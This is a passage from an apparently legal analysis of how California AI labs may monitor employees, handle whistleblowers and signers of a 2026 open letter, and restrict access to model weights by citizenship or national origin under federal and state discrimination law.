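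The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the service provider authorizes. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer that suspected one of its agents of disloyalty searched its own server for his email, and a federal appeals court held that the exemption covered the search. But many companies rent their email and chat systems. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a pager company had broken the act by giving a city transcripts of a police officer's texts, even though the city paid for the service. The Supreme Court later reversed a different part of that decision. A lab that uses an outside chat service would be wise to get its staff's written consent for the provider to hand over their messages.

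The exemption does not cover private accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a New York gym read a former employee's Hotmail messages using a password he had left saved on a work computer. Under the company's policy, staff had no privacy on its systems, but the messages were stored on Microsoft's systems, and a federal judge found a violation.

### Recording conversations and filming rooms

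California's Penal Code forbids recording or electronically eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless all parties agree. The state's Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. Another provision bars reading messages in transit without the consent of all parties. Each violation can cost $5,000.

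An executive in San Francisco who secretly records a meeting she attends commits no federal offense, because she consents as a party to it, but she may well break California law. A lab that has its model transcribe every video call should announce this at the start of each call, so that people who stay on have agreed to it. Consent is harder to get for email, because staff can give it in their contracts but a spouse or journalist who writes to them has not. Scanning incoming mail after it reaches the lab's server reduces the legal risk of doing so without the sender's consent.

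Silent video captures no conversation, so the federal act does not cover it. In *People v. Drennan* (2000), a California appeals court also overturned the conviction of a school superintendent who had hidden a camera in a principal's office, because the camera took pictures without sound.

California's constitution fills some of this gap. The California Senate's *AB 1331* (2025), an analysis of a surveillance bill, describes the constitutional right to privacy as "personal and fundamental". The state's Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that people can enforce this right against private organizations. Stanford athletes had challenged a rule that made them urinate in front of a monitor for drug tests. The court said that a person must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of it to win. The organization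 can answer that it had a good enough reason, and the person can reply that a less intrusive method would have worked. The athletes lost, partly because people who play college sports already expect physical examinations.

The same court applied these ideas to an office in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009). Abigail Hernandez and Maria-Jose Lopez shared an office at a home for abused and neglected children. Records showed that someone was using a computer there to view pornography at night. The director hid a camera in the office and turned it on only after the two women had gone home. It never recorded them or caught the person responsible. The court agreed that the women could reasonably expect not to be secretly filmed in an office with a door they could lock. But it held that the intrusion was too limited to be unlawful, given the director's reason for it and the precautions he took.

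OpenAI had a stronger reason for its conference room camera than the employer in Hillsides did, because it had already found a recorder in the room. A shared conference room is also less private than an office where someone might change clothes. But the Hillsides camera ran only at night, whereas a camera meant to catch someone retrieving a device may also film days of ordinary meetings. OpenAI could have limited this by pointing the camera at the television and deleting footage of the meetings. Recording the meetings' sound without everyone's consent would probably have broken California law, and asking for consent could have alerted the suspect. Published accounts of the camera mention only video.

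### Data rights and California's new surveillance laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees and job applicants since 2023. They can ask a large employer to show, correct or delete the personal information it holds on them, and to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes union membership, immigration status, precise location and the contents of messages not addressed to the company. The law's security exceptions let a lab refuse to delete logs that incriminate an engineer under investigation.

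Regulations under that act, in effect since January 2026, require an employer to weigh the risks and benefits in writing before it uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability, behavior or movements from systematic observation. Insider-risk scoring fits this description almost exactly. Employers that were already doing such processing have until the end of 2027 to finish the assessment. From January 1, 2027, a lab that lets software replace human judgment in decisions such as firing or promotion must also give notice, explain the results on request, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. These duties do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has authority to reach a different decision.

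On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, three of which limit how employers may monitor or discipline staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. But legislators had narrowed the surveillance bills so much that an employer relying on a summary of an earlier version would badly overestimate how much they restrict monitoring.

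AB 1331 restricts monitoring the least. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms and lets employees leave such tools outside. California already banned audio and video recording in bathrooms. The 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*, would have covered more staff areas and put conditions on cameras in some of them.

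AB 1883, which matters more to labs, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer anyone's emotional state or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system), according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Barnes & Thornburg note. An insider-risk team might want software that reads staff chat and flags people who sound angry or resentful, on the theory that they are more likely to steal something. This will be illegal in California even if the software doesn't analyze faces, because the law's definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect communications. A lab may still use software to flag someone who copies 40 gigabytes at midnight.

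SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must also notify the employee in writing, and the employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used. Employers also may not use such a system to infer a protected trait, such as religion or national origin, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. SB 947 can apply even when a lab's use of a human reviewer puts it outside the privacy regulations on automated decisions.

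The penalty under each of these laws is only $500 or up to $500 per violation, though courts can add other remedies. All three exempt defense and national security work, but only where the monitoring is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law or contract, so a lab could not use a single Pentagon contract to justify scoring the moods of its whole workforce.

Broader limits have repeatedly failed in California. Newsom vetoed SB 947's predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The California Senate's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes an earlier version of SB 947 that would have banned systems that use personal information to predict what workers will do. Another surveillance bill died in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB1221*), and a further bill was in an Assembly committee when its author canceled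 a July hearing (LegiScan, *CA SB238*).

Employers can therefore still get consent to most monitoring by making it a condition of the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) questions whether anyone should have to trade privacy for employment. The objection is fair, because a researcher who refuses one lab's monitoring policy will find much the same policy at its competitors. Courts have mostly accepted the trade. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that an executive who had signed a monitoring policy could not reasonably expect privacy on a company computer, even one he kept at home.

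### Prompts, staff chat, phones and travel

A lab may log every prompt its staff type into an internal model. Staff are sending the prompts to the lab's own system, so the lab is not eavesdropping on a conversation with someone else, and it may need the logs as an export-control record. The lab should still tell staff plainly that it keeps these logs, because people confide in chatbots. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee who emailed her lawyer from a work account, after being warned that the company might read it, could not keep the messages confidential. A researcher who asks the internal model to help her prepare a complaint against the lab could similarly expose her draft to the lab. The lab could reduce this risk by letting investigators open stored prompts only for a recorded reason.

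Searching staff chat for leakers carries more risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, citing The Information, reports that when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, OpenAI's security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack and email. The tool looks for files and channels containing the same information, then lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone.

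A search of stored work messages under a clear policy is probably lawful, and starting from the leaked text is less intrusive than reading everything. This approach also suits a case where 40 people had read a leaked training plan and the lab cannot polygraph them all. But having access to a document is weak evidence that someone leaked it. From July 2027, a lab that fires someone mainly because a model ranked her the most likely source will need independent corroboration. The lab also has to consider what leaked. It can pursue the source of an article about an unreleased model's architecture, but the source of an article about pay cuts may have had a legal right to talk.

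Employers mostly can't search their employees' personal phones. The federal Stored Communications Act may not protect the owner, since a federal appeals court held in *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012) that it did not cover texts and photos stored on a phone. But California's computer crime law forbids taking data from someone's device without permission, and a secret search of private messages would give the owner a strong claim under *Hill*. A security guard who finds an engineer's phone in a meeting room should therefore not scroll through it. Many companies require staff who read work email on their own phones to install management software. Installing it can justify the company in checking whether the phone is encrypted and erasing the work account, but it isn't consent to reading family messages. A lab worried about phones can issue its own or ban personal ones from sensitive rooms.

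A lab's foreign travel policy should rely on reporting requirements and control of company devices, without tracking staff. The lab may require everyone with access to model weights to report trips abroad and to leave work laptops at home or take a clean one. It may also block logins from certain countries. Applying these rules only to staff born in China would invite a discrimination claim. Tracking an employee's phone during a vacation would be hard to justify under *Hill*. In 2015 Myrna Arias, a sales executive in Bakersfield, sued the money transfer company Intermex, alleging that it had fired her for deleting an app that tracked her location even when she was off duty. The case settled, so it set no precedent, but few labs would want to defend a similar policy before a California jury.

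### Acting together over working conditions

The First Amendment does not stop a private company from firing someone for what they say, so staff depend on statutes for protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They may compare salaries, circulate a petition against longer hours, or talk to a reporter about pay or hours. An employer may not punish staff for these activities, spy on them, or give the impression of spying. Managers may observe a rally outside the front door, but searching Slack to find out who is planning it is usually illegal, even if the company's monitoring policy allows searches in general.

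In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, proposed that the Board presume some intrusive electronic monitoring to be unlawful. The Board never adopted her proposal, and her successor withdrew it in February 2025, but the older rule against targeting protected activity remains.

The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others, or whose recommendations on such matters carry weight. It also excludes managers who set company policy. A job title does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, and the employer has to prove that they are. A research lead who decides her team's assignments and recommends who gets promoted is probably excluded, while a famous scientist who has no direct reports and only reviews other people's code is probably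 protected. As a narrow exception, an employer may not fire supervisors for refusing to break the act. A lab's head of security would have a claim, for example, if the lab told him to find out who was organizing a union and fired him when he refused.

### Political activity

California's protection for employees' political activities does not exclude supervisors. The Labor Code forbids employers to adopt a policy that controls these activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court read "political activities" to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate.

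An employer may control what employees say on its behalf. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), a newspaper editor said he had lost his job for criticizing a politician on a radio program outside work. A California appeals court let him sue. The court accepted that the paper could decide what it printed, but said this did not let it control his political activity elsewhere. A lab may likewise require approval for papers published under its name and forbid staff to reveal its secrets in an op-ed. But it may not fire a researcher because she campaigns on her own time for a moratorium on AI development, even if the campaign would hurt its business.

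### Whistleblowers

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argued in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that AI staff had no dedicated protection. Federal statutes specifically protect whistleblowers in aviation, nuclear power and mining, but an AI researcher often had to recast a safety concern as a report of securities fraud. OpenAI employees did roughly this in a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about restrictive agreements. A company that had made no safety promises to investors would have been harder to report. State laws often required the whistleblower to identify a legal violation, but much of what worried AI staff was legal.

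California partly closed this gap with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026. The law protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The law also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a lab used leak-detection software to identify someone who had used that channel, that would be strong evidence in a retaliation suit.

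SB 53's whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator qualifies, but an engineer who works on speeding up training may not, even if she sees the same alarming result. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees but requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. Under both laws, an employee needs to show only that her report contributed to the lab's decision to punish her. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

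Confidentiality agreements cannot override these rights, but the general California law does not protect an employee from discipline for violating trade-secret confidentiality. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or if they file it in court under seal. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the immunity does not cover telling the press, the public or a competitor. It protects against lawsuits and prosecution, but not against being fired.

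OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 shows how much it matters who receives the information an employee shares. The three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers also said that working with outside evaluators was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026).

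If the only issue is what they told that organization, the whistleblower laws probably do not protect them, because a private evaluator is neither a government authority nor a manager. They would have a better case if they had first raised a covered danger internally at OpenAI and could show that doing so contributed to the firing. Proof that the company had approved the disclosures would also undermine its stated reason for the firing, though an at-will employer does not need a good reason to fire someone.

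In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that OpenAI's firings show that labs alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents. This is largely right. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but those reports are confidential.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security to regulators, Congress or their own managers. It would also protect them if they report weak security that could let someone steal the technology. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill does not appear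 to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon had more than 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

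OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so neither company has an obvious motive to punish signers. But an insider-risk team might be tempted to treat a signature as a warning sign, reasoning that people who fear their employer's technology are more likely to leak. The firings at OpenAI two months after the letter would seem to support that reasoning.

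Labor law gives the signers uncertain protection. They acted together, and in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court held that employees could distribute a newsletter that included appeals about state labor law and the minimum wage. But the Court also said that some political causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the Board refused to protect nurses who called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the patients. The letter is similarly about danger to society. Signers could argue that automated AI research also threatens their own jobs, but that concern does not appear in the text. The act also excludes many of the best-known signers because they are executives.

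A February 2026 letter has a somewhat better claim to legal protection. In it, Engadget reports, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The employees were addressing their own employers about work they might have to do, though the National Labor Relations Board could still decide that their main concern was the public.

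California's political activity law is a much firmer basis for protection in both cases. Asking the federal government to adopt a policy is plainly promoting a cause, and executives have the same protection as everyone else. The whistleblower laws add little, because the July letter reports no specific danger at any one lab.

| What a California lab's security team might do with the July list | Likely legal position |
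|---|---|
| Read it and check that the company's listed signers are real | Lawful |
| Remind all staff not to reveal secrets when they speak publicly | Lawful |
| Investigate a signer whose account copied model weights | Lawful, if it would investigate anyone else who did this |
| Search Slack for the people who organized the letter | Risky under labor and political activity law |
| Ask signers which colleagues share their views | Risky for the same reasons |
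| Raise a signer's insider-risk score | Very risky, especially if the score affects access or promotion |
| Remove a signer from a project because of the signature | Illegal |

Since signers published their own names, privacy law does not stop the lab from reading the list. But a risk score that the lab derives from the list is an inference about an employee, and such inferences can be personal information that she may ask to see. The May 2026 version of the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) would have banned using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity. The signed law dropped that ban, so a lab that searches for organizers does not break AB 1883, though the search could still be evidence in a retaliation case.

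A lab is better off keeping the list of signers out of its insider-risk system, even if it never acts on the list, because a signature on file could later serve as evidence of an illegal motive, just as the answer to an unnecessary health question could. A signature would also be a poor predictor of insider risk. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, relays a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, almost one in ten of its staff. A system that flagged them would overwhelm the security team with innocent people, including the chief executive.

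## Citizenship, national origin and ancestry as grounds for refusing access

Since the OpenAI engineer's arrest, the argument has been about where AI companies' staff come from. A lab worried about this might refuse Saudi applicants, anyone without a US passport, or anyone with family in certain countries. Refusing Saudis is plainly illegal. Requiring a US passport is illegal for most jobs, though some of the people it excludes have no claim under the main federal statute. A rule about relatives abroad may be legal, depending on how the lab words and applies it.

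A Chinese engineer on a work visa has Chinese national origin, Chinese ancestry, foreign citizenship and a temporary immigration status, and a different set of laws protects each. A US citizen born in Shanghai has the same origin and ancestry but needs no visa.

| Ground | Meaning | Main laws | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | The country a person or their ancestors come from | Title VII; California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) | Everyone, including US citizens |
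| Ancestry or race | Ethnic descent, such as Arab or Chinese | Title VII; FEHA; Section 1981, a civil rights law from the 1860s and 1870s | Everyone |
| Citizenship status | Whether someone is a citizen, permanent resident, refugee and so on | Immigration and Nationality Act (INA); Section 1981 | INA: protected individuals only; Section 1981: citizens and probably non-citizens in California |
| Visa status | The type of temporary permission to work | California regulations; possibly Section 1981 | Non-citizens in California |

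### National origin under Title VII

Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. A person can prove a violation by showing that national origin was "a motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if the employer had other reasons too. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law but does not have to pay damages.

Title VII covers access as well as hiring. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department had moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow from its intelligence division to a uniformed job with the same rank and pay. The Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms of her job, but the harm need not be significant. If a lab takes a researcher off its model-weights team because of where she was born, it can't defend itself by pointing out that her salary stayed the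 same.

Title VII does not mention citizenship. Farah Manufacturing refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen and lawful permanent resident, as a seamstress at its San Antonio plant because it hired only US citizens there. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this was not national origin discrimination. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 percent of the plant's workers, so Farah was clearly willing to hire them.

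The Court added that a citizenship rule does break Title VII if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Staff at the EEOC (2004) repeated this in an informal letter about couriers who handled passports. Figures on national origin helped Farah, but they might hurt a frontier lab. If most of the people excluded by a citizens-only rule came from China and India, they could argue that its effect was to discriminate by national origin.

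Title VII also has a general defense for cases where national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the business. Courts read the defense narrowly, and it does not cover race. A lab would have to show that nearly everyone from the excluded country was unfit for the job, or that it had no practical way to judge them individually. A lab that already vets its staff individually would struggle to show that doing so was impractical.

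### Citizenship under the immigration act

In 1986, Congress filled part of the gap left by *Espinoza*. *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (section 1324b of the U.S. Code) forbids employers with more than three staff to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, firing, or recruitment for a fee. It also forbids national-origin discrimination, but only by employers too small to be covered by Title VII.

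Only a "protected individual" can complain of citizenship discrimination under section 1324b. The term covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years of permanent residence, or three if they are married to a citizen. Those who apply on time can also lose it if they are not naturalized within two years, unless they are still actively pursuing naturalization. The government's processing time does not count toward the two years.

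This lapse particularly affects Chinese and Indian researchers, because neither China nor India allows dual citizenship, so some of their nationals put off naturalizing. A machine learning researcher who has held a green card for eight years may have less protection under section 1324b than one who got hers last spring. If the OpenAI engineer had been eligible for citizenship for more than six months without applying, the section would not have stopped OpenAI from rejecting him for not being a citizen.

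People on temporary work visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, are not protected individuals. Under section 1324b, a lab may reject everyone who needs it to sponsor a visa, but it may not exclude recent green card holders or refugees. The section also lets an employer prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, which Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* traces to a concern that the law might otherwise disadvantage citizens. This preference applies only to a choice between particular candidates, so it does not allow a lab to refuse to consider green card holders at all.

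The worker has 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department, which can bring the case before an administrative law judge. If the department does not, the worker can often bring a case herself. The judge can order the employer to hire her with back pay and can also fine the employer. The statute sets the fine for a first order at $250 to $2,000 for each person discriminated against, but inflation adjustments have since more than doubled those amounts.

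Section 1324b also restricts how a lab verifies a new hire's right to work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2019), the worker chooses which valid documents to show, and an employer may not demand a green card from non-citizens or a passport from citizens who seem "foreign". A lab that needs to know someone's citizenship for export control should ask for it separately from this check.

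For a lab, the biggest limit on section 1324b is that it covers hiring and firing but not how employees are treated in between. A lab that hires a green card holder and then denies her access to model weights because she is not a citizen has not violated the section, unless the restriction in effect forces her out. She would have to challenge the restriction under another law.

### Section 1981

The other law is Section 1981, which gives all persons in the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Congress passed it in 1866 to protect freed slaves and in 1870 extended it from citizens to "all persons", largely because California had been restricting the rights of Chinese immigrants.

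Section 1981 covers the terms of an employment contract as well as its making, so it can apply when an employee loses access. A plaintiff can sue without first going to a federal agency, usually has four years to do so, and faces no cap on damages. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per person, even for the largest employers. But Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, and the plaintiff must show that she would have been treated better without it.

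Section 1981 prohibits discrimination based on ancestry, but not discrimination based on birthplace alone. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a professor born in Iraq sued a college that had denied him tenure. The Supreme Court held that he had a claim if the college had discriminated against him because he was Arab, but not if it had done so only because he came from Iraq. In practice, a plaintiff can usually allege both ancestry and birthplace discrimination.

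The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) that U.S. citizens can also sue employers for citizenship discrimination. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized citizen, applied to Meta several times between 2020 and 2022. He alleges that Meta rejected him because it preferred H-1B workers, whom it could pay less. Meta argued that the law only guarantees everyone the same rights as white citizens, so citizens cannot be denied those rights because of their citizenship. Two of the three judges disagreed, reasoning that all persons do not have "the same right" to contract if some non-citizens have a greater right than citizens.

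Judge Lawrence VanDyke dissented. He thought the text was ambiguous but more naturally treated the rights of white citizens as a minimum. His reading matched that of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. In *Chaiffetz v. Robertson Research* (1986), that court rejected an American's claim that his British employer had refused to promote him because of his citizenship. An American who loses a job to a visa holder can therefore sue under Section 1981 in San Francisco but not in Houston.

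Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether non-citizens can use Section 1981 against a private company. The Fifth Circuit held in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) that they cannot, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that they can. The Second Circuit has the better argument, because Congress amended the statute in 1991 to say that it applies to "nongovernmental discrimination".

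The Ninth Circuit has held that section 1981 protects non-citizens, but that case concerned a law of the Northern Mariana Islands, not a private employer's policy. Meta did not dispute in *Rajaram* that non-citizens have this protection. The court already lets citizens sue a private employer for preferring non-citizens, so it would be odd if it did not let non-citizens sue one for preferring citizens. A California lab should assume that non-citizens can bring such a claim.

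Visa holders have a less certain claim. In *Juarez v. Northwestern Mutual* (2014), a New York federal judge let a man who already had temporary permission to work challenge an insurer's policy of accepting only citizens and green card holders. If an applicant instead needs the lab to sponsor a visa, the lab can argue that it rejects anyone who needs sponsorship, whatever their nationality, to avoid the cost and delay.

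### California's wider definitions

California's FEHA applies to employers with at least five staff. It forbids discrimination based on national origin, ancestry and race, and does not cap damages. The state's regulations define national origin much more widely than federal law does. The definition covers marriage to or association with people of a national origin group, membership in an organization that promotes the group's interests, a name associated with the group, and attendance at schools or religious institutions that its members generally use. It also covers an origin the employer wrongly attributes to someone.

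Under California law, a lab that rejects a researcher from Ohio because his wife is from Shanghai may have discriminated against him based on national origin. He does not need to prove that the lab was biased against his own origin.

The regulations also forbid discrimination based on immigration status unless the employer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it. FEHA's list of protected traits does not include immigration status, so a lab could argue that the regulations go further than the statute allows.

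Suppose a San Francisco lab hires only US citizens for jobs with access to model weights, and no government rule or contract requires this.

| Rejected applicant | Claim under section 1324b | Claim under Section 1981 | Claim under California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian with a two-year-old green card | Strong | Probable | Probable |
| Indian with an eight-year-old green card who never applied for citizenship | None | Probable | Probable |
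| Iranian refugee | Strong | Probable | Probable |
| Chinese engineer who needs an H-1B visa | None | Possible | Possible |

Any of these applicants could add a national origin claim if the lab had made exceptions for some nationalities, such as British applicants. If the lab instead hired the Canadian and the Indian but denied them access to the model weights, most of the claims under section 1324b would disappear, but the other claims would remain.

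### The security exceptions

All of these statutes except Section 1981 have an exception that a lab might hope to use for a security policy, but each exception requires a government rule or decision.

| Law | When the exception applies | What it excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(g) | A federal security program under a statute or executive order sets a requirement for the job or for entering its premises, and the person has not met it | Refusing to hire the person, or firing them |
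| INA, section 1324b | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination, or the Attorney General finds it essential for doing business with the government | Citizenship rules, but not national origin discrimination |
| FEHA | The United States or California has established security regulations that apply | Decisions based on those regulations |

Where it applies, the exception in Section 703(g) can prevent courts from reviewing a discrimination claim. Toy, an analyst who worked for the contractor DynCorp at an FBI office in Texas, alleged sex discrimination and retaliation after a supervisor revoked her access to the office and DynCorp dismissed her. According to Midpage, a site that summarizes court cases, the Fifth Circuit held in 2013 that the exception barred courts from reviewing her claim.

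But a lab that writes its own rule for access to model weights meets neither condition of the section 703(g) exception, because no federal program has imposed a requirement that an employee could fail to meet. Copying the 13 adjudicative guidelines into a company handbook does not change this. Even for a government contractor, the exception covers only decisions about hiring, firing and referral. Its text does not mention promotion or transfer.

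Even without relying on section 703(g), contractors can sometimes pass over a candidate whose security clearance would take too long. ACC Docket describes an example from the EEOC's 1989 guidance in which a company urgently needs a scientist with a clearance for a defense contract. Its best candidate has relatives in a communist country, and its security specialist expects her clearance to take longer than the contract will last. The EEOC considered it lawful to hire another qualified scientist who already had a clearance. The company's reason was the deadline, so the example would not help a lab that had no such contract and rejected a candidate only because it considered relatives in China a risk.

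Courts can also examine whether an employer really needed the clearance. Raytheon fired Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, after the government refused him a clearance. He alleged that the company had kept engineers of other origins who also lacked clearances. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that it could not review the government's refusal but could consider whether Raytheon had used the clearance requirement as a pretext for discrimination. Zeinali lost because he had too little evidence that Raytheon had treated comparable engineers better.

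The exception in section 1324b is just as hard to meet with a lab's own policy. The U.S. Department of Justice says that jobs that must go to people of a particular citizenship status are rare, and it tells employers to check the legal basis for each one. If a Pentagon contract requires citizens on one project, the lab may limit that project to citizens but may not extend the rule to the team that trains its next commercial model. Export law also seldom requires citizens-only hiring, and several companies have paid settlements after assuming that it did.

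### When a neutral rule stands in for national origin

Most labs will know not to reject someone because of where they were born. They are more likely to ask about travel, family, education or foreign funding, which can all matter to security but also correlate with national origin.

Someone rejected under such a rule can bring a claim of disparate treatment, alleging that the employer treated her differently because of a protected trait. A correlation between the rule and the trait does not prove this by itself. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension was due to vest. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension was not in itself age discrimination, even though older workers are more likely to have earned one. But an employer that used pension status as a stand-in for age would be discriminating. Courts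 also treat some criteria as equivalent to a trait because the two are so closely tied, as with a rule against gray hair and age.

She can also allege disparate impact, which does not require an illegal motive. Under the U.S. Code, the case has three stages:

1. The employee or applicant shows that a particular practice burdens people of one national origin more than others.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
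3. Even if it does, she can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination. A lab that excludes Chinese-born researchers on purpose cannot escape liability by proving that espionage is a serious threat.

Suppose 200 employees, 50 of them of Chinese origin, seek access to a lab's model weights. The lab is deciding between a rule that excludes anyone who has visited China in the past five years and a rule that excludes anyone who hid a trip from the company or let a foreign government pay for one.

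| Rule | Employees of Chinese origin who pass | Others who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visits to China | 10 of 50 (20%) | 144 of 150 (96%) | 0.21 |
| No hidden or government-funded trips | 48 of 50 (96%) | 147 of 150 (98%) | 0.98 |

These numbers are invented, but a rule against visiting China would probably produce similar ones, because employees with family there are more likely to visit. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. The lab would then have to show that visiting family in China makes an engineer more likely to steal weights. The second rule would be the obvious alternative for a plaintiff to propose, since it targets the conduct that worries the lab.

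The travel ban is also open to a disparate treatment claim. If the lab flags trips to China but ignores trips to the United Arab Emirates, where foreign intelligence officers could just as easily meet an engineer, it will need to explain why. A manager's email referring to "the Chinese guys" would make that explanation much less convincing.

**Relatives abroad.** Almost every first-generation immigrant has relatives abroad, so a rule that disqualifies people for having them has a severe impact on national origin groups. A rule that counts only relatives in China comes close to a rule against Chinese people. A lab could reply that it is concerned about pressure from the Chinese state, whose 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support intelligence work. That concern is a real reason to ask about the risk, but it applies much more strongly to a brother who works for the Ministry of State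 Security than to a cousin who runs a restaurant.

A private lab that assessed each relative individually, as clearance adjudicators do, would have a stronger business necessity defense than one with a blanket rule. California's protection for association with a national origin group would still apply, because it has no exception for careful assessments. It is safer to ask everyone whether anyone has tried to influence them through a relative, and to ask about particular relatives only when there is a specific reason.

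**Study at military-linked universities.** Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology belong to a group of seven Chinese universities with close ties to the country's defense industry. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred some graduate students and researchers with links to China's military from entering the United States. The proclamation lets the government refuse visas but does not require private employers to reject people the government has admitted, some of whom are now US citizens.

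If a lab rejects every graduate of these universities, almost everyone it excludes will be of Chinese origin, and many of them will have enrolled at 18 because of an exam score. If the lab also welcomes veterans of Israel's signals intelligence unit, as many technology companies do, it could argue that Israel is friendlier to the United States than China is. But that argument relies on the country, and a rejected Beihang graduate could argue that the lab was never concerned about military ties in general.

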